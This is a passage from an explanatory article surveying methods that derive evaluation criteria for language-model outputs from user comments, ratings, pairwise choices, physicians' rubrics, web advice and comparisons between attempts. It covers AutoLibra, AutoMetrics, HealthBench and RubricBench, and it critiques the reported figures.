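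An LLM judge then reads each run and gives it +1, −1 or "not applicable" on every metric. Zhu and colleagues call each +1 or −1 a trait. To check the metrics, GPT-4o compares the judge's traits with the aspects of the human comment on the same run. An aspect and a trait match only if they concern the same quality and are both positive or both negative. This gives two figures:

coverage = aspects that match a trait / all aspects

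redundancy = traits that match no aspect / all traits

Suppose the online shop has an agent that takes orders, and three customers comment on it. The metrics are speed, recovery from errors and checking details.

| Comment | Aspects | Judge's traits | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quick, but it didn't warn me that the hook can snap" | speed +, warning − | speed +, checking + | speed + |
| "It kept clicking a disabled button" | recovery − | speed −, recovery − | recovery − |
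| "Polite, and it confirmed the price first" | politeness +, checking + | speed +, checking + | checking + |

Three of the five aspects match a trait, so coverage is 60%. Three of the six traits match no aspect, so redundancy is 50%. Adding a fourth metric, for politeness, would raise coverage to 80%. But if the judge found the agent polite in all three runs, five of the nine traits would have no match, and redundancy would rise to 56%.

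Zhu and colleagues prioritize coverage. They generate 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keep those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and choose the least redundant. They then repeat the search with similar numbers of metrics until the result stabilizes.

"Redundancy" is a misleading name, because a trait without a match may still be important. The second customer may have noticed that the agent was slow but complained only about the button. Comments mention one or two aspects on average, so a judge with eight metrics will usually find things that nobody mentioned. Coverage can also be misleading, because a fault that nobody mentions doesn't lower it. If the agent leaked a customer's address and no one noticed, coverage could still be 100%.

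### What the comments added

The best metrics covered 88% of the aspects on WebArena and WebVoyager, two tests of agents that use websites. They covered only 60% on Sotopia, which tests social skills in role-played conversations, probably because its tasks are more varied. Coverage was less than 5% lower on held-out comments. Removing the examples of good and bad behavior lowered coverage by up to 30%.

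People checked samples from most of the steps. They fully agreed with 95% of the aspects, 92% of the judge's grades and 90% of the matches. They didn't directly check how the aspects were grouped into metrics, because that would have meant sorting more than 400 aspects by hand.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their metrics with experts' lists. WebVoyager's designers had put 44% of failures into one category, "navigation stuck". AutoLibra produced four narrower metrics for these failures, including how well the agent recovers from errors and whether it repeats itself. It also produced metrics for two problems the experts had overlooked: poor search strategy (7% of runs) and poor final summaries (18%). For Sotopia, the additions included negotiation tactics and knowing when to end a conversation.

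AutoLibra also missed things on the experts' lists. WebVoyager's designers blamed 25% of failures on misread images, which no AutoLibra metric covers. The commenters had seen the runs as text, without screenshots, so they could hardly have noticed this. On Sotopia, five of the experts' seven dimensions had no counterpart, including keeping secrets and following social rules. The AutoLibra team argues that its metric for achieving goals often covers some of them, but the comparison is a good reason to supplement an expert's list with one derived from comments rather than replace it.

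Most of the comments came from five of the paper's authors, who are experts on AI agents. For CoGym, in which people work with an agent on tasks such as planning a trip, the team instead used 197 runs with comments from the actual users. All nine metrics derived from these comments fitted into the five failure categories that CoGym's designers had already listed, so ordinary users' comments produced finer distinctions but no new category. The overlooked metrics came from the authors' comments.

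The metrics also helped two researchers improve an agent that plays Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. In each round, they derived metrics from 18 runs and rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores on them, ignoring whether it won. After three rounds, its success rate had risen from 33.3% to 52.7%, according to the paper's table, although the text gives 25% to 55%. The rate covers all 40 tasks, but they used only six of these to derive the metrics.

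Some of that gain must come from two skilled people studying the agent closely, but a second experiment depended less on their skill. The team trained a small web-browsing model on the runs with the top 10% of total metric scores, and its success rate on WebVoyager rose from 34.8% to 39.7%. Training on runs where a judge thought the agent had reached its goal brought no significant improvement.

### From ratings to weighted criteria

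Ratings are easier to collect than comments but harder to learn from. A thumbs-down on the lantern description doesn't tell the shop whether the customer disliked the false promise or the sentence about the hook. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, have a language model suggest possible reasons, then use statistics to see which suggestions fit the ratings. There are four steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads the task description and some rated outputs, and writes 17 candidate metrics. Ten are LLM judges with one criterion each, five are judges with detailed rubrics, and two are general judges tuned on the rated examples.
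2. **Retrieve.** The tool adds a bank of 48 existing metrics from language research, each with a short description. A search program and a language model use the descriptions to pick the 30 most relevant candidates.
3. **Regress.** A statistical method weights the candidates by how well they track the ratings.
4. **Report.** The user gets the best metrics with their weights and correlations.

The regression has to cope with up to 30 metrics, many of them similar, and often fewer than 100 ratings. Ordinary regression can easily fit chance patterns in such data. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares, which first combines all the metrics into a single score. It looks for the weights

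w* = the w of length 1 that maximizes cov(Xw, y)²

X is a table of scores with one row per output and one column per metric, converted to z-scores so that different scales don't matter. The ratings are y, and Xw is the combined score. Covariance (cov) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The predicted rating is then

ŷ = βt, where t = Xw* and β = (t · y) / (t · t)

When only one combined score is used, each metric's weight is proportional to its covariance with the ratings. In an invented example, three metrics have covariances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Dividing these by √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 gives weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0. A description with z-scores of 1, −1 and 2 on the three metrics has a combined score of 0.8 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.2.

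The tool keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits the formula again. Finally, it removes any generated metric with a negative weight, since a higher score on those metrics is supposed to indicate something good. An existing metric, such as length, can keep a negative weight.

These weights are stable, but a weight of 20% doesn't mean that the criterion accounts for 20% of what people wanted. Two nearly identical criteria both get large weights because each correlates with the ratings.

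The team tried the method on the 100 product descriptions that Shankar and colleagues had graded as good or bad. The top five metrics included the two general judges, avoiding prohibited content such as links and product weaknesses, using a suitable tone, and search engine optimization. Avoiding links and weaknesses clearly matches criteria that Shankar's team had set, but their list didn't mention search engines. The language model may have taken that criterion from the task description, and product descriptions that were good in other ways may also have scored well on it. Ratings can show that a criterion correlates with approval, but not that the raters had it in mind.

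### How well the metrics track ratings

Ryan and colleagues measure success with Kendall's correlation, which takes every pair of outputs and compares the order given by a metric with the order given by people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Without ties, a correlation of 0.3 means that the metric orders 65% of pairs the same way people do. This table compares AutoMetrics with an LLM judge that uses the instructions written for human raters. The team ran both methods with two language models.

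| Task | Judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel planning | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

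The abstract reports an improvement of up to 33.4% over an LLM judge, and the paper attributes this figure to the product descriptions, but the table doesn't support it. On that task, the correlation more than doubled with GPT-4o-mini, from 0.161 to 0.334, and rose by 40% with Qwen3-32B. The 33.4% looks like the correlation of 0.334 misread as an improvement. The real gain is larger, but uncertain because the judge's 0.161 has a margin of error of 0.14.

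The paper also describes AutoMetrics as the best method on all five tasks, which is true with Qwen3-32B, though sometimes by a tiny margin. With GPT-4o-mini, it was best on only three, and its correlation on travel planning was indistinguishable from zero. Even the highest correlation in the table, 0.382, leaves a lot of disagreement with people.

The travel task had only 72 rated plans, and the regression used 37 of them. With so few, some existing metrics can correlate with the ratings by chance. Ryan and colleagues found evidence of this in separate tests with Qwen3-32B, where the correlation on travel planning was 0.433 with generated metrics alone but 0.329 with the whole bank. The tool therefore ignores the existing metrics by default when it has fewer than 80 ratings. On three larger datasets, results stopped improving at about 80 ratings.

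A metric can track ratings on one dataset for the wrong reasons, so the team added two checks. For sensitivity, a language model makes each output worse, and the check counts how often the score falls. For stability, another set of edits changes the wording but not the quality, and the score should stay the same:

sensitivity = share of outputs whose worse version gets a lower score

stability = 1 − average absolute change in score after a harmless edit

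Suppose a metric scores three descriptions 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. It scores their worse versions 0.50, 0.65 and 0.62, so sensitivity is 2/3 because only the first two scores fell. After harmless rewording, the descriptions score 0.78, 0.75 and 0.60, an average change of about 0.023, so stability is about 0.98. Both checks are necessary because a metric that gave every output the same score would have perfect stability and no sensitivity.

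On three datasets, the derived metrics detected 81.0% to 97.8% of the worse versions. This result is reassuring, but the test was not a hard one. A language model chose how to damage the outputs, so LLM judges may notice the damage easily. Sensitivity also counts any fall in the score, however small, and doesn't show whether the metric reacts to faults that users care about.

The team also used AutoMetrics to improve an airline service agent on 25 training tasks. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the team optimized for actual success instead. That is a difference of one task, so the two methods did about equally well. However, the derived metrics weren't independent of the success scores, because the team had used those scores in place of human ratings to derive them.

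Derived metrics also tend to work less well with a different judge. Ryan and colleagues recommend deriving them again when a better model comes out.

### Finding rules behind people's choices

Developers collect choices between two answers in large numbers to train and rank models. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and the one that a person preferred. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of rules that would lead a language model to make the same choices. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method in which people write the rules, known as a constitution, and a model applies them. The aim here is to find

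the list c, with at most n rules, that maximizes agreement(people's choices, the model's choices under c)

A language model is given one pair of answers and the choice between them, and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to every pair and either votes for one of the answers or marks the rule as irrelevant. The method discards rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs as too narrow. It ranks the others by the number of votes that match the choice minus the number that don't, so a rule that is right on 60 pairs and wrong on 35 scores 25.

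The team tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with human choices between answers. They derived rules from 65 pairs of answers and had GPT-4o apply them to 65 others. The rules made little difference with the original choices, because GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences. A more informative test reversed all the choices, so the less popular answer counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices on its own, but with 66% when given rules derived from them. With 324 pairs for each step, the figures were 34% and 61%. The rules therefore conveyed preferences that GPT-4o wouldn't have applied on its own. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules.

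Choices can reveal preferences that people might not put in a comment, such as a preference for overly long answers. On Chatbot Arena, selecting the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with 57.1% of people's choices, and the rule applied to nearly every pair. That agreement is only slightly better than chance, however, and longer answers may also contain more information. On AlpacaEval, selecting the answer with a numbered list agreed with 73.4% of choices, but the rule applied to only 12% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues warn that their rules correlate with choices without necessarily being the reasons for them, and that several different lists of rules may fit equally well.

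### A list of rules doesn't decide every case

Suppose the rules favor brevity, politeness and detail, and one description of the lantern is short and polite while another is more detailed. The short one wins a majority vote of the rules, two to one. An LLM judge with the same rules might give detail more weight here and pick the detailed one.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used six language models to derive rules from three sets of choices, then held the rules fixed while changing the method of choosing between the options in new pairs. An LLM judge and a majority vote agreed on only 73% of these pairs. The judge matched people's choices 64.5% of the time and the majority vote 60.7%. The judge's advantage may come partly from its own preferences, in which case 64.5% overstates how well the rules explain people's choices.

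The difference shrank when the team improved the rules by discarding weak candidates early, showing a model where mediocre ones failed and having it rewrite them. The judge and the majority vote then agreed on 78% of pairs, with accuracies of 65.5% and 64.6% respectively. With the improved rules, a company that uses the majority vote can see exactly which rules decided each case and loses only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

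Models also interpret rules differently. When two models both considered a rule relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favored only 72% of the time. The same model agreed with itself 81% of the time across repeated runs, so chance explains some but not all of the disagreement. Clifford and colleagues found that rewriting the rules barely helped. Anyone who publishes a derived list of rules should therefore name the model that applied them and say how it combined them.

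### Qualities that distinguish models and qualities people want

In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) look for qualities, which they call "vibes", that distinguish two models. GPT-4o reads batches of five prompts with both models' answers and names scales on which the answers differ, such as formal to friendly. Two smaller language models then judge which answer is higher on each scale. Each judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

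The team keeps a scale if the two judges agree reasonably well and one model tends to score higher than the other. The team then fits a formula that uses the remaining scales to predict which model wrote an answer. GPT-4o proposes more scales based on the pairs that the formula gets wrong. A second formula predicts which answer people chose.

The team compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, where Llama ranked higher than its benchmark scores would suggest. Llama's answers were funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and voters tended to favor all three traits. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote a list of ten common qualities in advance, such as conciseness and logical rigor.

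| Accuracy on new pairs | Discovered qualities | Predefined list |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 80.3% | 72.1% |
| Which answer people chose, all prompts | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| Which answer people chose, science and coding | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| Which answer people chose, writing and chat | 62.0% | 59.5% |

The qualities VibeCheck discovered were much better than the predefined list at telling the models apart, but no better overall at predicting people's preferences. They predicted preferences better only on writing and chat. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes VibeCheck as better than the predefined list at predicting preferences.

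The method probably explains this result. Each new round looks for pairs where the formula named the wrong model, rather than pairs where it predicted the wrong choice. Two extra rounds raised its accuracy at naming the model from 68.7% to 80.3%, while its accuracy at predicting choices fell from 60.0% to 59.3%. The search therefore favors habits that identify a model, and those habits may not matter to the model's users.

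Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that voters may prefer an engaging answer because it is also more accurate. A tool that derives criteria from users' votes can produce different qualities from one run to the next, so a company should run it more than once before changing its criteria.

### What the pairs allow people to choose

If both answers in every pair are polite, people's choices can't show whether they care about politeness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those that people express in it.

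The method finds differences between answers before asking a language model to describe them. It converts each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns 32 recurring differences, of which about four are active in any one pair. The researchers give GPT-5 five pairs in which a difference is strong, and it describes that difference in words. A smaller model then uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the labels correlate significantly with the autoencoder's values for that difference.

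Everything up to this point uses only the answers, so a company could check what its pairs can measure before paying anyone to choose between them. The choices come in with a logistic regression:

Pr(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the strength of one difference, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts the total into a probability. Including ℓ keeps a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for, say, examples. If β is 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises an even chance to 62%.

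The researchers applied this to seven datasets, after removing most questions with objectively correct answers. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and similar formatting raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. Jokes helped on Reddit but hurt in two other datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, so criteria derived from one group of users may be wrong for another. Averages also hide individual tastes. In the Community Alignment dataset, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

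Choices can be misleading about what people dislike. In that dataset, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. About 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. A criterion that rewards staying on the subject would be more useful than one that penalizes any mention of sustainability, which would also penalize relevant mentions in answers about solar panels.

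Voters often preferred an answer that fulfilled a harmful request to one that refused it. An evaluator can describe such a preference accurately and still decide not to reward it, as with a liking for flattery. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes against these refusals and recalculated the rankings. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Arena's rating scale, where a 50-point lead means an expected win rate of about 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

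The described differences predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained only to predict choices reached 0.766, so the described differences leave out some of what influences people.

### Checking one signal against another

Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, which let Movva and colleagues test their method. An LLM judge found that at least one of the active differences matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive differences chosen at random. The choices therefore reflect some of the reasons people give, but the rate of random matches shows that the matching procedure is rather loose.

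*Beyond Preferences* (2026) combines choices with written statements of principle. Half of its final rules come from people's choices between answers and half from constitutions that stakeholders wrote themselves. It scores the rules from choices with the formula

score = correct predictions / (relevant pairs + α)

The constant α prevents a rule from scoring high on the basis of a few lucky cases. If α is 5, a rule that is right on all three relevant pairs scores 3/8 = 0.38, while one that is right on 60 of 80 scores 60/85 = 0.71. The written rules get no score because they aren't tied to particular answers. People can therefore include a principle that no pair tested, such as protecting customers' privacy, but nobody has checked whether that principle predicts their choices.

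The shop could go further by creating the choices itself. Suppose its customers complain about exaggerated claims. It could write two versions of the lantern description, identical except that only one promises children will never fear the dark again, and show customers both in random order. If most people chose the version without the promise, the promise would be the reason. The shop couldn't learn that from choices between descriptions that also differ in length and tone.

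## Deriving criteria from experts, written guidance and differences between outputs

When users can't judge a language model's outputs, evaluators need another source of criteria. Customers can tell a shop that its descriptions are dull, but a patient may be happy with a chatbot's dangerous advice about blood thinners. Evaluators can instead ask experts, search for advice that experts have published, or compare several attempts at a task to see how they differ. The cheapest option is to let a language model write the criteria on its own.

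### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is probably the best-known benchmark with criteria from experts. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, and the benchmark has 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, gives a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

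Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria a reply meets. As with the lantern description, the score is the points earned minus penalties, divided by the positive points available.

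Suppose a parent asks whether a child with a cold needs antibiotics. The rubric has the antibiotics criterion, worth 7 points, and two criteria invented for this example: 5 points for listing symptoms that require a doctor and −8 for suggesting leftover antibiotics. A reply that only explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses scores 7/12 = 0.58. A reply that also lists the symptoms but suggests leftover antibiotics scores (7 + 5 − 8)/12 = 0.33.

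Agnoli's team used the rubrics to grade AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. On nearly 3,500 questions, the overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. They averaged 283 words, which may be too short to include everything the physicians wanted. Their length doesn't explain the false or harmful claims, though. When a physician had anticipated a specific claim of this kind, 22.2% of the overviews made it.

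### How well physicians and the judge agree

HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations and cover matters such as referring emergencies and asking for missing information. Physicians graded replies against these criteria so that OpenAI could check the judge. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians graded the same reply on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

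HealthBench measures a judge's agreement with physicians using macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies the criteria that a reply meets and how well it identifies those that the reply fails. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and physicians compared with one another scored 0.681. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, though neither figure is high.

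Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians wouldn't reduce the variation in grades much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of that variation and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about borderline ones.

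Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Evaluators could reduce some of this disagreement by adding the missing facts, but some conversations omit facts on purpose to test whether the model asks for them. The effect also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

These figures describe the 34 shared criteria, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations. The judge may do better on the conversation-specific criteria, because it is easier to check whether a reply recommends a double dose of warfarin than whether it is suitably cautious. Physicians also disagreed with each other slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgment.

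### The evidence behind experts' criteria

*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench's rubrics for not explaining why one criterion is worth 7 points and another 5. It proposes generating medical criteria from official treatment guidelines instead, so that each criterion has a source.

The experts' criteria mostly agree with guidelines. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench. After setting aside 150 that weren't clinical, such as those on formatting, it found a supporting guideline passage for 881 of the other 985, or 89%. Guidelines contradicted only 28 and didn't address 67. A criterion without a supporting guideline may still be right, but the 28 that contradict guidelines are worth rechecking.

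*HealthBench Professional* uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as writing notes or looking up research. At least three physicians write and revise each rubric in three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on the benchmark even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access.

*ClinConsensus* changes the design further by using 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases and giving no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10, so a model can't earn points for a few easy remarks.

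*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has stricter rules for writing criteria. Each criterion describes one behavior, and no medical claim counts twice within an item. The wording must match the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different requirements. Separate clinicians check the evidence. Physicians must also declare conflicts of interest, which is sensible because their criteria determine how companies' products rank.

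### Advice that experts have already published

Most evaluators can't hire 262 physicians, but experts publish a lot of free advice on how to do their jobs. In *EvalAgent*, Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025) built a tool that turns this advice into criteria.

One example in the EvalAgent paper is a request for help with an academic talk on coffee intake and research productivity. EvalAgent has a language model write questions about the type of task, such as "what are the key components of an academic talk", because searching for the request itself would mostly find pages about coffee. It searches the web for each question, rates the pages for expertise and relevance, and keeps the best five. The model then answers the question from each page, merges the answers, rewrites them as criteria for this talk and ranks them by relevance. One resulting criterion, which the user never mentioned,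 is that the talk should focus on big-picture questions.

The team compared these criteria with three other kinds. People rated how obvious and useful each criterion was, and a language model checked how many of the criteria GPT-4o's first drafts already met.

| Source of the criteria | Rated obvious | Usefulness (1 to 3) | Met by first drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, split into its requirements | 96% | 2.94 | 79% |
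| A language model's own list | 78% | 2.67 | 65% |
| Web advice | 58% | 2.46 | 57% |
| People | 73% | 2.69 | 78% |

The web criteria were the least obvious and the hardest to meet, as the team had hoped, but raters found them the least useful. The raters may have undervalued advice that was new to them, or some of the advice may have mattered less.

The web criteria work better as an addition to a language model's criteria than as a replacement for them. On their own, they covered 50% of the criteria that people had written or approved for the same tasks, compared with 62% for a slightly longer list from a language model. The two lists combined covered 74%. A list of 60 criteria from the model alone, about as long as the combined list, covered only 69%, so the web added some relevant criteria that the model had not generated.

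Wadhwa and colleagues also call the web criteria the most "actionable", meaning that a model can revise a draft to meet them, though this depends on the measure. The web criteria left the most room for improvement, but GPT-4o fixed the same share of unmet criteria (77%) whether they came from the web or from a model's list.

Some professional standards never appear in published advice because everyone in the profession takes them for granted. To find these standards, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FinProBench*, collected 1,723 documents produced by professionals in 57 financial occupations. They had a language model list the qualities of each document and kept those that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents. For example, brokerage analysts' reports always include a section on risks, even though the people who order the reports don't ask for one.

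The documents made little difference for 30 conventional occupations, where rubrics based on them scored 90.7% on the team's measure of quality and rubrics based on the prompt alone scored 89.2%. For 27 more specialized occupations, the scores were 99.1% and 78.0%. However, the method doesn't separate standards from habits, so the rubric may reward an empty opening paragraph if most reports have the same one.

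### Comparing attempts at the same task

Neither experts nor published advice can cover every fault a model might produce. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in a rubric by grading several attempts at the same task and comparing them.

In one example, a user asks for a Total column on the Q3 sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric has three reasonable criteria. One attempt uses formulas, another pastes in the finished numbers, and a third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet.

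| Criterion | Formulas | Pasted numbers | Formulas and a restyled header |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Q3 sheet has a Total column | met | met | met |
| Each total is correct | met | met | met |
| No other sheet is modified | met | met | depends on the judge |

The pasted numbers will be wrong as soon as someone edits a monthly figure, yet this attempt scores as well as the first. Hasanbeig and colleagues define four defects that such a comparison can reveal:

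- **Unfair:** good attempts fail a criterion because it requires something the task doesn't.
- **Incomplete:** attempts differ in a way that matters, but no criterion covers the difference, as with the pasted numbers.
- **Non-discriminating:** every attempt gets the same verdict, as with the first two criteria in the table.
- **Uncheckable:** the judge can't settle the verdict from the evidence, as with the restyled header.

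A criterion that doesn't distinguish between attempts can still be worth keeping. For example, every attempt should leave a customer's private data alone, and a criterion that checks this can catch a future attempt that doesn't.

RubricCraft uses one AI agent to grade the attempts and cite evidence for each verdict, a second to look for defects, and a third to repair the rubric. It can then grade the same attempts again, so any change in the scores comes from the rubric rather than from new attempts.

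The team tested RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three models. They compared its rubrics with plain ones that the same model wrote from the task and the starting workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for the plain rubrics. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the 190 spreadsheets that the benchmark's check accepted, while the plain rubrics failed 2.6%.

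RubricCraft's advantage in these results came from how it writes a first draft. Its prompt is more detailed, and it has access to the differences between the starting workbook and the correct one, which the plain rubric's author didn't have. The team built the rubrics in this test from single attempts, and the first drafts did about as well as the repaired versions, so the results don't show that comparing attempts works.

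A separate experiment repaired the first drafts of the rubrics by comparing the three models' attempts. This changed 29 rubrics, 20 of them on tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. On 27 tasks, the repaired rubrics covered 48.6% of the fixes the benchmark required, up from 38.5%. AI reviewers examined 19 of the 20 additional repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. They also found that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong on 11 of these 19 tasks, so comparing attempts can also expose errors in reference solutions.

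The method can miss mistakes that every model makes. One of the harmful repairs led the rubric to accept an error that all three models shared. Similarly, if every model turned the father's remark about the lantern into a promise to all parents, comparing their descriptions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use differences between a strong model and a weak one. For each criterion they calculate

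edge = share of the strong model's replies that meet it − share of the weak model's replies that meet it

The tool starts with the draft rubric that has the highest average edge. It then has one model write a reply that meets every criterion, has another model look for what that reply lacks, and adds criteria for the omissions. It drops any criterion whose edge is below −0.10. The resulting scores agreed with those from experts' rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's scores did.

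Dropping criteria this way assumes that the strong model is better in every respect. Suppose two of five descriptions from the shop's newer model contain false promises, and none of three from its old model do. The editor's criterion then has an edge of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the tool would delete the one check that caught the new model's fault.

### Criteria that models write on their own

The simplest method is to give a language model the task and ask it for a rubric. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Models wrote clear criteria that suited the task and applied them consistently, but they scored less reliably when scoring required facts or specialist knowledge. A model can write the criterion "the dosage is correct" without knowing the correct dosage, so an evaluator should supply a reference answer for such criteria.

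GER-Eval also found that the criteria worked less consistently across models than within one. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey of rubrics that it is a mistake to generate a rubric once and use it with every model. A less drastic remedy is to use the same judge throughout a comparison.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines several models to produce rubrics in large numbers. Each model receives the question and a sample answer, because rubrics that models write from the question alone tend to be generic. Another step merges their lists of criteria. Finally, a model compares two excellent answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a check that the code handles unusual inputs and stays fast on long ones. The resulting dataset has about 110,000 questions with rubrics. Those for writing and medicine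 average more than 30 criteria each.

Training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with these rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 22.8 to 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. In a more controlled test, the team kept the questions from an older training set and replaced only its rubrics, which raised the score from 47.7 to 62.1.

The team trained the small model to satisfy long lists of criteria, and HealthBench grades replies with such lists, so the model's HealthBench score doesn't show that it gives better medical advice than GPT-5. On GPQA, which has one correct answer per question, the science version of the same model scored 58.5% and GPT-5 scored 85.7%.

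### Model-written and human-written criteria compared

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write criteria as well as people do. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, favoring difficult cases such as those where the worse answer was longer or looked more professional. Annotators who hadn't seen the answers wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each task. LLM judges then chose the better answer in each pair with no criteria, with their own criteria, or with the human-written criteria.

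| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The judges' own criteria helped a little, but the human criteria added another 22 to 28 points. The judge and the pairs stayed the same, so the difference came from the criteria.

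One user wrote only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria, like most correctness benchmarks, rewarded guessing over asking. They checked whether the calculation was right, so the model's judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%.

Longer lists didn't solve the problem. The best of five generation methods recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, and 68.7% of the criteria it generated matched none of them. The paper's term for this second figure, "hallucination rate", is too harsh, because a criterion that the annotators left out can still be valid. But Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time with just two human criteria per task, compared with 58.0% with a full list of its own. Repeatedly revising that list made almost no difference.

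*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine. Models captured the general intent of physicians' rubrics but not their clinical detail, and showing them human rubrics for similar questions helped. Together with Rubricon's results, this suggests that a model needs outside evidence, such as real replies or experts' examples, more than extra reasoning.

The gap on RubricBench partly reflects the choice of pairs, and it may be smaller on ordinary ones. The result also counts against the argument that people can't settle their criteria in advance. The annotators worked from the instructions alone, and judges using their lists still picked the preferred answer more than 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did check some of the lists against other models' answers, so the lists weren't completely independent of outputs. Still, a careful person can evidently write most of the important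 criteria before reading either answer.

### A test for every criterion

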